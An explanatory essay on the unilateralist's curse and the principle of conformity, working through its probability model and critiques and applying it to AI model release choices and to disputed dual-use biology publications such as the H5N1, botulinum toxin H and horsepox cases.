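# The unilateralist's curse as a guide to AI release and publication decisions

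## What the unilateralist's curse says

The unilateralist's curse is the tendency for an initiative to go ahead too often when any one of several well-meaning actors can independently decide to take it. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg, all at Oxford, named it in a 2013 working paper and published the final version in the journal *Social Epistemology* in January 2016. Their examples range from nuclear secrets to a surprise birthday party. The same problem can arise in artificial intelligence, because several laboratories may be able to reach a similar result at about the same time, and each can publish it without asking the others.

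*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) begins with a group of scientists who are working on an HIV vaccine and accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. They must decide whether to publish the details, which could help other researchers prepare defences but could also help somebody build a weapon. Most of the group think publishing is too risky, but one scientist disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, so it can no longer be kept secret.

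None of the scientists is selfish, and the one who talks may have thought about it as hard as the others did. The problem is that any one of them can publish, so the work stays secret only if all of them keep quiet. The chance that someone favours publishing rises with the size of the group, whatever the merits of publishing. Bostrom and colleagues use the term "unilateralist situation" for any case in which each member of a group can carry out or block an initiative regardless of what the others think. From here on, "capable actor" means a person, laboratory or state that can take the step without anyone else's consent.

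### The winner's curse

The name plays on the winner's curse, an older idea from auctions. Thaler and Imas (2025), in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?*, trace it to engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, who noticed that when the company won drilling rights, it usually found less oil than it had hoped for. The sites it won were the ones where its own geologists had been unusually optimistic. The same thing happens when students bid on a jar of coins. The average bid is well below the value of the coins, but the winner almost always overpays.

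Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, measured this effect by running four sealed-bid auctions in each of twelve classes at Boston University, with 419 business students in all. The students bid on piles of coins or paper clips without knowing that every pile was worth exactly $8.00. Their guesses averaged $5.13, but the winning bids averaged $10.01, so winners lost about two dollars on average. A few very high bids pulled up that mean, and in 22 of the 48 auctions the average winning bid was below $8.00. Still, winning bids rose with both the number of bidders and the uncertainty about what a pile was worth. The students hardly lowered their bids when they faced more rivals, though they should have, because winning against twenty-five people is stronger evidence of having guessed too high than winning against three.

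Bostrom and colleagues keep this structure but change the motive. A bidder wants a bargain for herself, whereas an actor in a unilateralist situation wants to take the step only if it is good for everyone. The problem remains because the actor with the most optimistic estimate still decides the outcome. But an oil company that overestimates a site loses its own money, while a scientist who overestimates the value of publishing spreads the loss over everybody else.

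### The model

Suppose N actors are each considering the same step. The step has a true value for the common good, V*, which is positive if it makes the world better off and negative if it makes the world worse off. No actor knows V*, so each relies on an estimate, which equals V* plus an error d. The errors are independent random draws from a distribution F, where F(x) is the probability that an error is at most x. Each actor goes ahead if its estimate is above zero.

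Now take a harmful step, so that V* is below zero. An actor wrongly favours it when the error is big enough to lift the estimate past zero, that is, when d is greater than −V*. That happens with probability 1 − F(−V*). The actor judges correctly with probability F(−V*), all N actors judge correctly with probability F(−V*)^N, and the probability that at least one of them goes ahead is therefore

P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

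If V* = −1 and the errors follow a standard normal distribution, with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the harm is about as large as a typical error. A single actor wrongly takes the step only 15.9% of the time. The table shows what happens with groups of such actors. Its last two columns apply the same reasoning to a step twice as harmful and to a beneficial step.

| Capable actors | Harmful step (V* = −1) goes ahead | Worse step (V* = −2) goes ahead | Beneficial step (V* = +1) never happens |
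|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15.9% | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| 4 | 49.9% | 8.8% | 0.06% |
| 5 | 57.8% | 10.9% | 0.01% |
| 10 | 82.2% | 20.6% | under 0.01% |
| 20 | 96.8% | 36.9% | under 0.01% |

Bostrom and colleagues describe the probability as "passing 50% for just four agents", but they are rounding up from 49.9%, and it first exceeds 50% with five. The row for twenty fits another of their examples, in which any of the world's twenty most technologically advanced nations could cool the planet by spraying sulphate particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but one goes ahead and lowers the temperature. If the project were mildly harmful and the twenty governments erred as the model assumes, the chance that at least one would go ahead is about 97%.

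The curse is worst for steps that are only somewhat bad, where honest people can easily mistake a negative value for a positive one. As the column for V* = −2 shows, it weakens as the harm becomes plain. Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas prove in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013) that P approaches 1 as N grows, unless errors have a maximum size and the harm exceeds it. In that case nobody makes a big enough mistake, and P stays at zero. The proof is that in all other cases F(−V*) is below 1, so F(−V*)^N shrinks towards zero as N grows.

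The last column shows why the bias runs in one direction. A harmful step is taken if just one actor is too optimistic about it, while a beneficial step is missed only if every actor is too pessimistic. The group will therefore lean towards action even if individual errors are balanced around the truth.

This may surprise readers who know Condorcet's jury theorem, which holds that if each person is more likely right than wrong, and their errors are unrelated, the group's verdict becomes more reliable as the group grows. The two results are compatible because a jury acts on something like the average of its members' estimates, while in a unilateralist situation the outcome depends on the highest. As the group grows, the average gets closer to the true value, but the highest estimate moves further from it. With standard normal errors, the highest of five estimates exceeds the true value by 1.16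 on average, and the highest of twenty by 1.87.

### The principle of conformity

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity as the remedy. Under this principle, an actor in a unilateralist situation who cares about the common good should become less willing to act alone, until the group as a whole would no longer be expected to act too often. They describe three ways to do this.

The most obvious remedy is for the actors to talk. If they pool their data and reasoning, they may come to agree, and even a plain average of their estimates is far better than any single estimate. With five actors and V* = −1, a group that acts on the average of its estimates takes the harmful step only 1.3% of the time, against 57.8% when each acts on its own. But the actors may not know who the others are, or they may share everything and still disagree. Talking is also sometimes dangerous, because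 they would have to share an information hazard, which is true information whose spread creates a risk. For example, the HIV scientists would reveal the airborne strain by asking the world's virologists whether to reveal it.

An actor who cannot talk to the others can still correct its own estimate. Careful bidders do this in auctions by asking what the item would be worth given that their bid turned out to be the highest, and then bidding less. Similarly, an actor in a unilateralist situation can ask what the step would be worth given that everyone else had considered it and decided against it. The actor's decision changes the outcome only in that case, because if anyone else acts, the step happens anyway.

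Bostrom and colleagues work this out for a simple setting. True values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, each actor's reading adds noise with the same variance, and everyone acts only if their reading exceeds the same threshold. The best threshold is 0 for a lone actor, 0.54 for two actors and 1 for four. On average, half of any reading is noise, so a lone actor who reads 0.54 should expect a true value of 0.27 and go ahead. But if there is a second actor and she assumes that his reading came out below 0.54, the expected value drops to zero and she has no reason to act.

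If all four actors use the threshold of 1, they avoid most harmful steps and still take most beneficial ones. They take the harmful step (V* = −1) 8.8% of the time instead of 49.9%, and the beneficial one (V* = +1) 93.8% of the time instead of 99.9%. If only one of the four adopts the threshold, the harmful step still goes ahead 41.8% of the time, so a single careful laboratory among several careless ones does little to reduce the risk.

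Sometimes the actors receive only a signal too crude to set a threshold on. In a small example from the 2013 draft, each actor sees a green or a red light, and a green light is right three times in four. In a larger group, the best policy is for each actor to act on green only some of the time. If good and bad steps are equally common and matter equally, three actors should each act on a green light about 70% of the time, and ten actors about 22% of the time. When the step is good, enough actors see green that at least one will probably still act.

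Correcting for the curse requires people to know roughly how many others could act, how reliable everyone's judgment is, and whether the others are making the same correction. Bostrom and colleagues concede that an exact calculation typically won't be possible. People can still make a habit of asking, before they act, how many others could have done the same thing already and why they haven't.

The remaining approach constrains what each actor does without changing what it believes. Bostrom and colleagues call this "comply in action, defy in thought", meaning that each actor keeps its own opinion but lets the group or an agreed rule decide. Almost any rule that produces a single decision for the whole group will do. In their deliberately silly example, the tallest person able to act decides for everyone. With five actors, that rule cuts the chance of the harmful step from 57.8% to 15.9%,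 because only one person's error counts. A majority vote among the five cuts it to 3.1%. Where no vote is possible, each actor can imagine one and act only if it expects that most of the others would approve. Actors can also defer to laws or professional customs that already assign the decision to somebody. Or they can build a new procedure, as American microbiologists did in 1974 when they suspended research on recombinant DNA (splicing genes from different organisms) until a conference at Asilomar the next February could agree on guidelines.

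Two difficulties with this third route matter a great deal for AI. The first is that national law lifts the curse only within one country. Between countries, it creates a new unilateralist situation in which the most permissive government decides. The second is deciding who gets a vote. If only actors capable of taking the step can vote, the electorate leans towards action, because some of those who thought the step a bad idea never built the means to take it. People whom the step would affect also have a claim to be heard, and they usually far outnumber those who can take it, but outsiders often cannot judge a secret without learning it. As a partial solution, the draft suggests that insiders ask themselves how outsiders would vote if they knew what the insiders know.

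### When one actor can block

The reverse of the curse is the spoiler case, in which one actor can stop something that the others rightly want. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate it with a Norse myth in which Hel, who rules the underworld, agrees to release the god Baldr if everything in the world weeps for him. Everything does except one giantess, so he stays dead. Similarly, a single signatory can block a treaty that all must ratify, and any of the five permanent members of the United Nations Security Council can veto a resolution. Some vetoes plainly serve national interests, while others may come from an honest but unusually pessimistic estimate of what a resolution would do.

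The same mathematics applies, with the sign reversed, when any of N actors can block a beneficial step. The probability that at least one of them wrongly does so is 1 − (1 − F(−V*))^N. For five actors with V* = +1 and standard normal errors, this is 57.8%, the same as for five actors who can each take a harmful step with V* = −1.

A universal veto therefore would not solve the unilateralist's curse. If no laboratory could publish until every other laboratory agreed, the decision would pass from the most optimistic laboratory to the most pessimistic one, and too little would be released. The principle of conformity also applies to blocking, because someone about to stop an action that everyone else favours has the same reason to doubt their own estimate as someone about to act alone.

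### What the model takes for granted

Four assumptions do most of the work, and real decisions about AI strain all of them.

The simple model assumes that the actors all care about the common good and disagree only about what serves it. A company with a product to sell has other reasons to release, and those reasons can lead to bad releases that humility about its estimates would not prevent. The model also leaves out that actors may respond strategically to what they expect from each other.

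The basic model of the curse assumes that the actors' errors are independent. If five laboratories all trust the same mistaken safety test, they behave more like one actor than five, so simply counting laboratories can mislead.

One assumption is that the value of the step does not depend on who takes it. This is reasonable for the airborne virus, since the details are equally dangerous whoever reveals them. It is less reasonable for software, because a developer who warns the people at risk and publishes safeguards with a model has arguably done something different from a thief who posts the same files.

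The curse also depends on a single actor being able to produce the effect. Once one scientist has disclosed a finding, the others can no longer keep it secret by staying silent. If a step takes effect only when several actors take it, or only after others have done much more work, the most optimistic actor does not decide the outcome alone.

This list does not include irreversibility. Bostrom and colleagues hold that a milder form of the curse also affects reversible steps, because reversing a mistake takes resources, the damage may come before anyone notices, and actors who disagree may keep undoing each other's work. But the curse is most severe for steps that nobody can undo, which is why it matters so much how a developer releases a model.

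### Ways to release a model

A language model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it answers. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose weights the public can download. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run the model, alter it, and remove its safeguards. The developer cannot recall it. If a hosting site deletes its copy, that deters casual users, but determined ones can find the files elsewhere. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls such releases "one-directional": a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one.

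Under hosted access, the weights stay on the developer's own servers, and users send requests through a website or a programming interface. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, notes that the provider can then monitor use, cut off a customer, or withdraw the model altogether. Commey also lists drawbacks, including that the provider can read users' prompts and exclude people through price or eligibility rules. Offering hosted access is still a unilateral decision, but the developer can reverse it.

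Staged release means publishing in steps, over time or to selected users first, so that the developer can watch the effects and others can prepare. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, places it near the cautious end of a six-level scale: fully closed, staged, hosted, available through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open, which includes the training data and code. A leak can cut a staged release short. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them twelve days after the hosted launch, before the planned release.

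The stakes of a release depend on what people can already get. Its marginal risk is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and information make possible. If users can get roughly the same capability from a substitute, the release may add little benefit or harm. In the model, V* is then close to zero, regardless of who acts.

### Who decided, and whether the decision was wrong

Calling a release an instance of the unilateralist's curse makes two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that the most permissive actor capable of the release determined the outcome. The second is that the outcome was worse than restraint would have been. Showing that most laboratories would have refused a release and that the most permissive one went ahead supports the first claim but does not by itself establish the second.

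The claim about control is nearly true by definition. When any one actor can take a step alone, the most optimistic actor decides whether it happens, and this applies to good steps as well as bad ones. Suppose that half of all possible steps are worth +1 and half −1, and that five actors can each take any of them. Nearly all the good steps go ahead, and so do 57.8% of the bad ones, so about 37% of the steps taken are mistakes. That is far too many, but it is still a minority, so someone who knows only that a step went ahead in a unilateralist situation should bet that it was a good one.

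More detailed knowledge can reverse that bet. If exactly one of the five favoured the step and the other four had each studied it and judged it harmful, the chance that it was harmful is above 99% in the model. This result depends entirely on the assumptions of equal competence and independent errors, and it requires four actual judgments. The absence of a release is a poor substitute for such a judgment. A laboratory that has not released something may have judged it dangerous, but it may also have been protecting a product or waiting for a better version, or it may never have considered the question.

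To settle the claim about value, one has to compare the consequences with what would have happened otherwise. This is sometimes easy, as with the landowner Thomas Austin, who in 1859 decided on his own to import a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia, as many others could have done. His decision was a mistake, because the rabbits' descendants stripped large areas of farmland. The comparison is often hard, as it is for the American magazine *The Progressive*. Its staff believed that nuclear secrecy was feeding the Cold War, so in 1979 they pieced together and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb, which perhaps four governments knew and all had kept secret. Their decision clearly determined the outcome, but some thirty-seven years later Bostrom and colleagues thought it was perhaps still too soon to say whether the magazine had been wrong.

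## Would careful actors fall into the trap?

The actors in the basic model mean well, but each acts on its own estimate without asking why nobody else has acted yet. Their errors are also independent. Both assumptions can make the curse look worse than it is in practice. Another difficulty for the argument is that many people who acted alone turned out to be right.

### Actors who reason about each other

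Sami Petersen's LessWrong post *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* models the story of the HIV scientists as a game. Publishing is equally likely to be good or bad for the world. Each scientist has a private impression of which it is, and that impression is right with probability p, which is greater than one half. The scientists decide at the same time and cannot talk to each other.

Suppose that every scientist simply follows their own impression, and consider one who thinks publishing would be good. As before, her decision matters only if nobody else publishes, and in that case all of the other n − 1 scientists must have formed a bad impression. Hers cancels one of theirs, which leaves n − 2 bad impressions, and the probability that publishing is good is

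1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^(n − 2))

With 75% accuracy, this probability is 25% for three scientists and about one in 1.6 million for fifteen. She should therefore keep quiet, even though she has heard nothing from the others. In game theory terms, following one's own impression is not an equilibrium, because a scientist who expected the others to do it would do better by doing something else.

Petersen takes this reasoning from *Convicting the Innocent* (Feddersen and Pesendorfer, 1998), which models juries that can convict only if every juror agrees, just as silence requires every scientist to agree. A juror's vote then matters only if all the others vote guilty, so a juror who privately leans towards innocence may decide that the others can't all be wrong, and vote guilty too. In the model, requiring unanimity can lead to many wrongful convictions and many wrongful acquittals, and a larger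 jury may be more likely to convict an innocent defendant.

But always keeping quiet doesn't work either. If the others would stay silent whatever they thought, she learns nothing from their silence and has only her own impression to go on. That is 75% likely to be right, so she publishes. The equilibrium lies in between and resembles the policy for red and green lights: scientists with a bad impression stay silent, and those with a good one publish with some probability x. A colleague then stays silent with probability 1 − px if publishing is good, and 1 − (1 − p)x if it is bad. The right value of x is the one at which n − 1 such silences exactly offset one good impression:

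((1 − (1 − p)x) / (1 − px))^(n − 1) = p / (1 − p)

This assumes a threshold of 50%, meaning that the scientists want to publish whenever good is more likely than harm. For fifteen scientists with 75% accuracy, x is about 15%. If the paper is harmful, each scientist has a 25% chance of wrongly thinking it good and then a 15% chance of publishing, or a little under 4% overall. The chance that at least one of the fifteen publishes the harmful paper is therefore 43%. The table compares this with other ways the same fifteen people could decide.

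| How the fifteen decide | Harmful paper appears | Good paper never appears | Wrong overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each follows their own impression | 98.7% | under 0.01% | 49% |
| Each reasons strategically | 43% | 18% | 30% |
| One of them decides for all | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Majority vote | 1.7% | 1.7% | 1.7% |

Strategic reasoning prevents more than half of the harmful publications, but it also keeps some good papers from being published. Fifteen careful scientists who cannot talk to each other still do worse overall than any one of them would alone. Adding more scientists doesn't help, because the two error rates settle at about 42% and 19%. A stricter threshold only trades one error for the other. If the scientists want to be 70% sure before publishing, they publish the harmful paper 12% of the time but withhold the good one 67% of the time.

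A vote does so much better because it uses all fifteen scientists' impressions. Without a vote, each scientist has to guess what the others think only from the fact that they haven't published, and can't tell a colleague who liked the idea but held back from one who hated it.

The equilibrium is also fragile. Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proved that when identical actors cannot communicate, the best strategy they can all share is an equilibrium, so no actor can improve the expected result by switching strategy alone. But if the shared strategy involves chance, an actor who switches alone doesn't make the expected result worse either. Suppose one of the fifteen scientists goes back to publishing whenever their impression is good. The chance of a harmful publication rises from 43% to 55%, the chance of missing a good one falls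 from 18% to 5%, and the overall error rate stays at 30%. That scientist has no reason to stop, but if all fifteen do the same, the overall error rate returns to 49%. Armstrong adds that the group could probably do better by giving its members different roles, and the single decider in the table is an example.

Petersen accepts the original result for actors who follow their own judgment and does not present any of this as a refutation. Bostrom and colleagues had already recommended this kind of correction. Petersen does complain that they were too generous in writing that rational actors lift the curse, but in context that phrase refers to actors who, unlike the silent scientists, know each other's conclusions and therefore agree.

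Real people do reason like this to some extent. Guarnaschelli and colleagues (2000), in *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules*, tested the jury problem in a laboratory with groups of three or six people. Under the unanimity rule, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their own information pointed to innocence, roughly as the theory predicts. The group verdicts fitted the theory less well. Feddersen and Pesendorfer had expected more wrongful convictions under unanimity than under majority rule, but there were fewer. Coughlan (1997), in *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts*, had already shown that jurors can have good reason to vote honestly if they can talk first, or if a hung jury leads to a new trial, and that unanimity then beats every other rule. Scientists can also talk first, but once one of them has published, they cannot undo it and decide again.

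Evidence from auctions is mixed. Bazerman and Samuelson's students hardly lowered their bids when they faced more rivals, but Petersen cites a study by Hendricks and colleagues (2003) that found firms bidding quite rationally in federal auctions. Game theorists call players like the students "cursed". In *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), a cursed player understands that her rivals act on what they know, but overlooks that what they know also bears on what the prize is worth to her. The model allows any degree of this neglect, from none to full, so players can be partly cursed.

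The firms are probably a poor guide to one-off decisions about dangerous knowledge, because an oil company bids repeatedly and learns after each win how much oil was there, whereas a scientist who has just made an airborne virus has no similar chance to learn from earlier decisions.

### Errors that actors share

Petersen's scientists still make their mistakes independently, but real experts often make the same mistakes. One way to model this is to split each actor's error into a shared part and a private part. The correlation between two actors' errors is then 0 if all the error is private and 1 if all of it is shared. The table applies this model to five actors and the same two steps as before, one harmful (V* = −1) and one beneficial (V* = +1).

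| Correlation of errors | Harmful step, anyone can act | Harmful step, majority vote | Beneficial step missed, anyone can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.8% | 3.1% | 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 41.4% | 10.6% | 1.5% |
| 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |

The second column shows that the curse weakens as the actors become more alike, until five actors are no more dangerous than one. For twenty actors, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the chance of the harmful step from 97% to about 65%, so counting laboratories alone can greatly overstate the danger.

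Shared errors also weaken the remedy, because a vote lets one person's mistake cancel another's but can't cancel a mistake that everyone makes. Li and Hai (2026) show in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* that with any positive correlation, adding voters can't bring a majority's error rate below a certain minimum. In the example here, that minimum is 7.9% at a correlation of 0.5, whereas with independent errors the rate could get arbitrarily close to zero. Voting still helps, though. If harmful and beneficial steps are equally common, it cuts the overall error rate of the five from 21% to 11%, compared with a cut from 29% to 3% if their errors were independent.

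If the actors' errors are correlated, a lone optimist should also be less troubled by the others' disagreement, because they may all be making the same mistake. When exactly one of five actors favours a step, a correlation of 0.5 lowers the chance that the step is harmful from above 99% to about 86%. An 86% chance of harm is still a good reason to hold back, though no longer an overwhelming one.

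It is hard to know how closely laboratories' errors match when they judge a release. Li and Hai measured something related by collecting 174,384 votes from 28 language models that were asked to check facts, mathematical solutions, computer code and common misconceptions. Between open-weight models from different families, the correlation of errors averaged about 0.6. When they ran the same model several times, the median correlation was 1.00, so repeat runs added almost no information. Unlike the value of a release, the answers to these questions were known. Even so, if laboratories rely on language models to assess their own releases, their judgments may be less independent than the number of laboratories suggests.

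### Lone actors who were right

Bostrom and colleagues, who introduced the unilateralist's curse, concede that it is far from clear that following the principle of conformity in the past would have made the world better. Much of what people now regard as progress came from mavericks whose contemporaries wanted to stop them.

Bostrom and colleagues put this more bluntly in their 2013 draft than in the published paper. They admit that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Catholic Church and stopped promoting the idea that the Earth goes round the Sun, and they call this "embarrassing for our argumentation". They offer a partial way out in a footnote, since it is unclear whether many others could have done what Galileo did, or whether everyone involved cared only about the common good. In the 2016 version, they keep the general concession but drop Galileo, along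 with quotations from Thomas Huxley and J. B. S. Haldane praising defiance of authority.

Its main example is instead Daniel Ellsberg, whose leak of the Pentagon Papers revealed how hopeless the American military position in Vietnam was. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers presumably thought that leaking them would do no good. If he had imagined a vote among those colleagues, he would have kept quiet. The draft had used Ellsberg to raise a different worry, that a rule that helps people coordinate also helps groups that are already too powerful. A criminal cartel, for example, might collapse sooner if each mafia boss acted on his own judgment. The published version leaves this worry out.

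Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the rare, spectacular successes of acting alone and forget the more numerous failures. They also suggest that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider vote that included the many outsiders who would have wanted the papers published. This accounts for the example but creates a problem, because an actor who can choose who votes can usually find a group that approves.

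Their most interesting reply is that the curse may have done good by offsetting an opposite fault. If scholars in past centuries deferred too much to authority, a bias towards acting alone would have brought them closer to the right level of boldness. Suppose that five actors in the basic model all undervalue every step by 1, on top of their usual random errors. When each can act alone, they take the harmful step 10.9% of the time and miss the beneficial one 3.1% of the time. If they switch to majority voting, they almost never take the harmful step, but they miss the beneficial one half the time because nothing now offsets their undervaluing. The draft compares correcting only one of the two biases to putting a new boot on one foot and leaving an old moccasin on the other.

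Whether people are still too timid is an open question. *Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?*, a blog post about the paper, suggests that the ordinary urge to conform may already correct for the curse, in which case adding a deliberate rule would overcorrect. Bostrom and colleagues think that science, at least, has changed since the Enlightenment, because scientists now win prizes for being original and first.

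The draft also argues that the mavericks may simply have been lucky, a reply the published version omits. A gambler can bet foolishly and win, and humanity's repeated bets on science may have been one big bet that happened to pay off. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the explanation affects the advice: if the mavericks were merely lucky, people should adopt the principle now, but if they were correcting for too much deference, people should adopt it only where that deference has gone.

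*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that people's deference to the group has not disappeared and never will. People still follow the crowd, stay loyal to their group and punish dissenters, so a general rule of conformity would slow progress further. The essay cites Stanislav Petrov, Oskar Schindler, Ignaz Semmelweis and Harriet Tubman as people who did good by acting alone. It accepts that some fields, such as weapons technology, need special care, but says people already understand the dangers there. It concludes that those who want someone to hold back should argue from specific harms.

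That last piece of advice is sound, but the examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because a list of heroes can't show how often acting alone goes well. The curse doesn't imply that acting alone usually goes badly, either. Most of the steps taken in the earlier five-actor example were good, and actors can take such steps too often even when most of them are good.

Several of the heroes also faced a different problem. The people who opposed Schindler and Tubman were not well-meaning colleagues who judged their actions less beneficial, and a commenter on the essay says the same of Galileo's and Ellsberg's opponents. Petrov, a Soviet officer who dismissed a warning of American missiles as a false alarm, held back from a step that others might have taken. Semmelweis fits better, since the doctors who rejected his advice to wash their hands presumably wanted their patients to live. But a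 hospital could try handwashing and stop if it failed, whereas nobody can undo the publication of a virus.

Another commenter imagines a population in which 90% of people take their opinions from one guru and the other 10% follow many different gurus. Agreement among the 90% is weak evidence, and the 10% may be the better guide if they all reach the same view. This is the problem of shared errors again, and it gives a dissenter a fair reason to discount a majority. The commenter advises thinking unilaterally but acting multilaterally, which is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

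In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the argument but thinks institutions often already deal with the problem. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to catch such problems. An entrepreneur can back an idea that most people consider worthless, because the market needs people to try such ideas. In the model's terms, neither of them decides the outcome alone, since others can still stop the drug or refuse to buy the product.

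Armstrong thinks the curse matters most where society has not yet built such protections. His example is leaded petrol, which went on sale in the 1920s, when governments could do little about pollution. New technologies are another case, especially when a large company can reach so many users at once that regulators would struggle to withdraw a popular but harmful product. In 2016 he placed future artificial intelligence in this category, but not the systems of the time.

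Armstrong is also concerned about small chances of enormous harm. Experts' estimates of rare disasters vary widely because there is little data, and this makes the curse worse. In the basic model, doubling the typical error raises the chance that one of five actors takes the harmful step from 58% to 84%. His example is research that gives flu viruses new and dangerous abilities. When critics challenged it, the researchers pointed to internal reviews and to reviewers who shared their priorities. Science had developed these safeguards for much smaller risks.

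## Hazardous biology papers: bird flu, botulinum toxin and horsepox

Biosecurity researchers were the first to use the curse as practical advice. Much of biology is dual-use research, whose results can be used for good or harm, and a scientist who publishes a dangerous method can't take it back. Of three disputes between 2011 and 2018, the curse fits the last, over horsepox, fairly well. It explains much less about the bird flu dispute, and the mistake over botulinum toxin H was too much caution, the opposite of what the curse predicts.

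### Bird flu

The H5N1 strain of bird flu rarely infects people, but between 2003 and 2018 it killed 454 of the 860 people with laboratory-confirmed infections. It had not caused a pandemic because it did not spread easily between people. In September 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier, of the Erasmus Medical Center in the Netherlands, told a conference in Malta that his team had made the virus contagious among laboratory mammals. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) describes how Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who has laboratories in Wisconsin and Tokyo, reached much the same conclusion with a different experiment. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*.

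The US government had funded the research, and its expert advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), reviewed both papers. Late in 2011 the board recommended that the journals leave out certain details. Only selected scientists would have received the full versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. The board wanted health officials to know that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus, without telling anyone else how to make one.

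A few months later the board changed its mind. In February 2012 the authors presented unpublished data at a meeting of the World Health Organization (WHO) and then revised their papers. At the end of March the board discussed the findings with them, consulted flu and security experts, and considered classified information. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records a unanimous vote to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and a 12-to-6 vote to publish Fouchier's after some changes.

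The split over Fouchier's paper was partly about facts. The majority did not think his altered virus was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air, while the minority thought it probably was. The majority also expected the results to help health officials recognise dangerous strains in the wild. The minority replied that existing surveillance was too slow to catch such a strain before it spread, and that watching for laboratory mutations might distract people from the natural ones that mattered.

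The board also concluded that nobody had yet built a workable system for giving sensitive results only to people with a legitimate need for them. Its original plan had depended on such a system. Without one, the realistic choice was between publishing the results and withholding them.

*Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, after the Dutch government tried to apply export controls to the work. Flu researchers meanwhile observed a moratorium on experiments of this kind, but later mostly resumed them under new policies for vetting proposals before funding.

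At least two groups could have published, and probably more could have followed. The board noted that both had used well-known techniques, and it expected other laboratories to consider similar experiments. But both groups wanted to publish, and two-thirds of the board, which had earlier asked for redactions, came to agree, so neither group was acting alone against more cautious colleagues. If publishing Fouchier's paper was a mistake, most of the board made it too. A majority vote after sharing information is close to what Bostrom and colleagues recommend.

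The curse better describes the decision to run the experiments, since each team needed agreement only from its own institution and funder. Earlier consultation was possible, because the US government could have examined the risks when it was deciding whether to fund the work. The board said that people should identify such problems early in the research, not when a manuscript is ready. By the time the board met, Fouchier had announced his main finding in Malta, so redaction could protect only the details.

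Lewis and colleagues found the argument over publication still largely unresolved in 2018. They describe a dilemma in which nature is one of the "bad actors". Publishing the results helps anyone who wants to misuse the virus, but withholding them helps the natural virus by keeping knowledge from the people who monitor it.

### Botulinum toxin H

In 2013 a group of researchers reported a new type of botulinum toxin, one of the most poisonous substances known. Doctors had antitoxins for the seven known types, A to G, but the researchers found that these did not neutralise the new one, which became known as type H. They therefore asked the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* to let them withhold the toxin's genetic sequence, which authors would normally put in a public database. The journal agreed because no antitoxin yet existed.

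Lewis and colleagues point out that withholding the sequence also kept most other laboratories from working on a treatment. When other researchers eventually received samples, they found that the toxin was a hybrid of known types and that the existing antitoxin for type A neutralised it, which contradicted both original claims. They published these results in 2016, about three years after the first announcement.

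The discoverers' caution was understandable given what they believed about the antitoxin, but they were wrong, and secrecy made it harder for others to find the error. They could have tested the claim without publishing the sequence by sending samples to a few trusted laboratories before announcing anything. Lewis and colleagues also think the worst plausible outcome was a new weapon for terrorists, not a global catastrophe, so the benefits of at least limited disclosure may have outweighed the risks.

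This was closer to the spoiler case than to the usual unilateralist situation, because one group could withhold something that others needed. Only the discoverers had the strain at first, so nobody else could have published the sequence, and there was no majority of other capable actors holding back. A scientist who took the curse to mean "when in doubt, keep quiet" would have made the same mistake. The principle of conformity is a better guide here, since it applies to blocking a step as well as to taking one.

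### Horsepox

In 2016 David Evans and his team at the University of Alberta recreated horsepox, a virus that scientists believe is extinct in nature, from DNA ordered from a commercial supplier. Horsepox doesn't make people ill, but it is closely related to the virus that causes smallpox, which killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century before a global vaccination campaign eradicated it. Only two secure laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia, officially hold smallpox virus. Critics feared that Evans's work would help somebody get around those controls by making the virus from scratch.

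Tonix Pharmaceuticals, a New York company, funded the project. According to NPR's *Did Pox Virus Research Put Potential Profits Ahead of Public Safety?* (2018), the DNA cost about $100,000. Tonix wanted to develop a safer smallpox vaccine, though Evans told the WHO that he wanted to show that scientists could recreate a poxvirus.

The project passed the reviews that applied to it. Inglesby (2018), in *Horsepox and the need for a new norm*, notes that the university's biosafety officers approved the work and that the team reported following the Canadian safety standard. But biosafety reviews mainly protect laboratory staff and people nearby from infection, and the greatest danger here came from the information in the paper. Evans said that the authorities "may not have fully appreciated the significance" of what he was doing.

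Evans also sat on the WHO committee that oversees smallpox research, but he told its members about the experiment only after finishing it, in an unscheduled presentation in November 2016. Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist attending his first meeting, called it "a unilateral act". Evans maintains that the WHO had some warning. In 2015 he told another WHO working group that he was discussing a contract with a company that wanted to synthesise a poxvirus.

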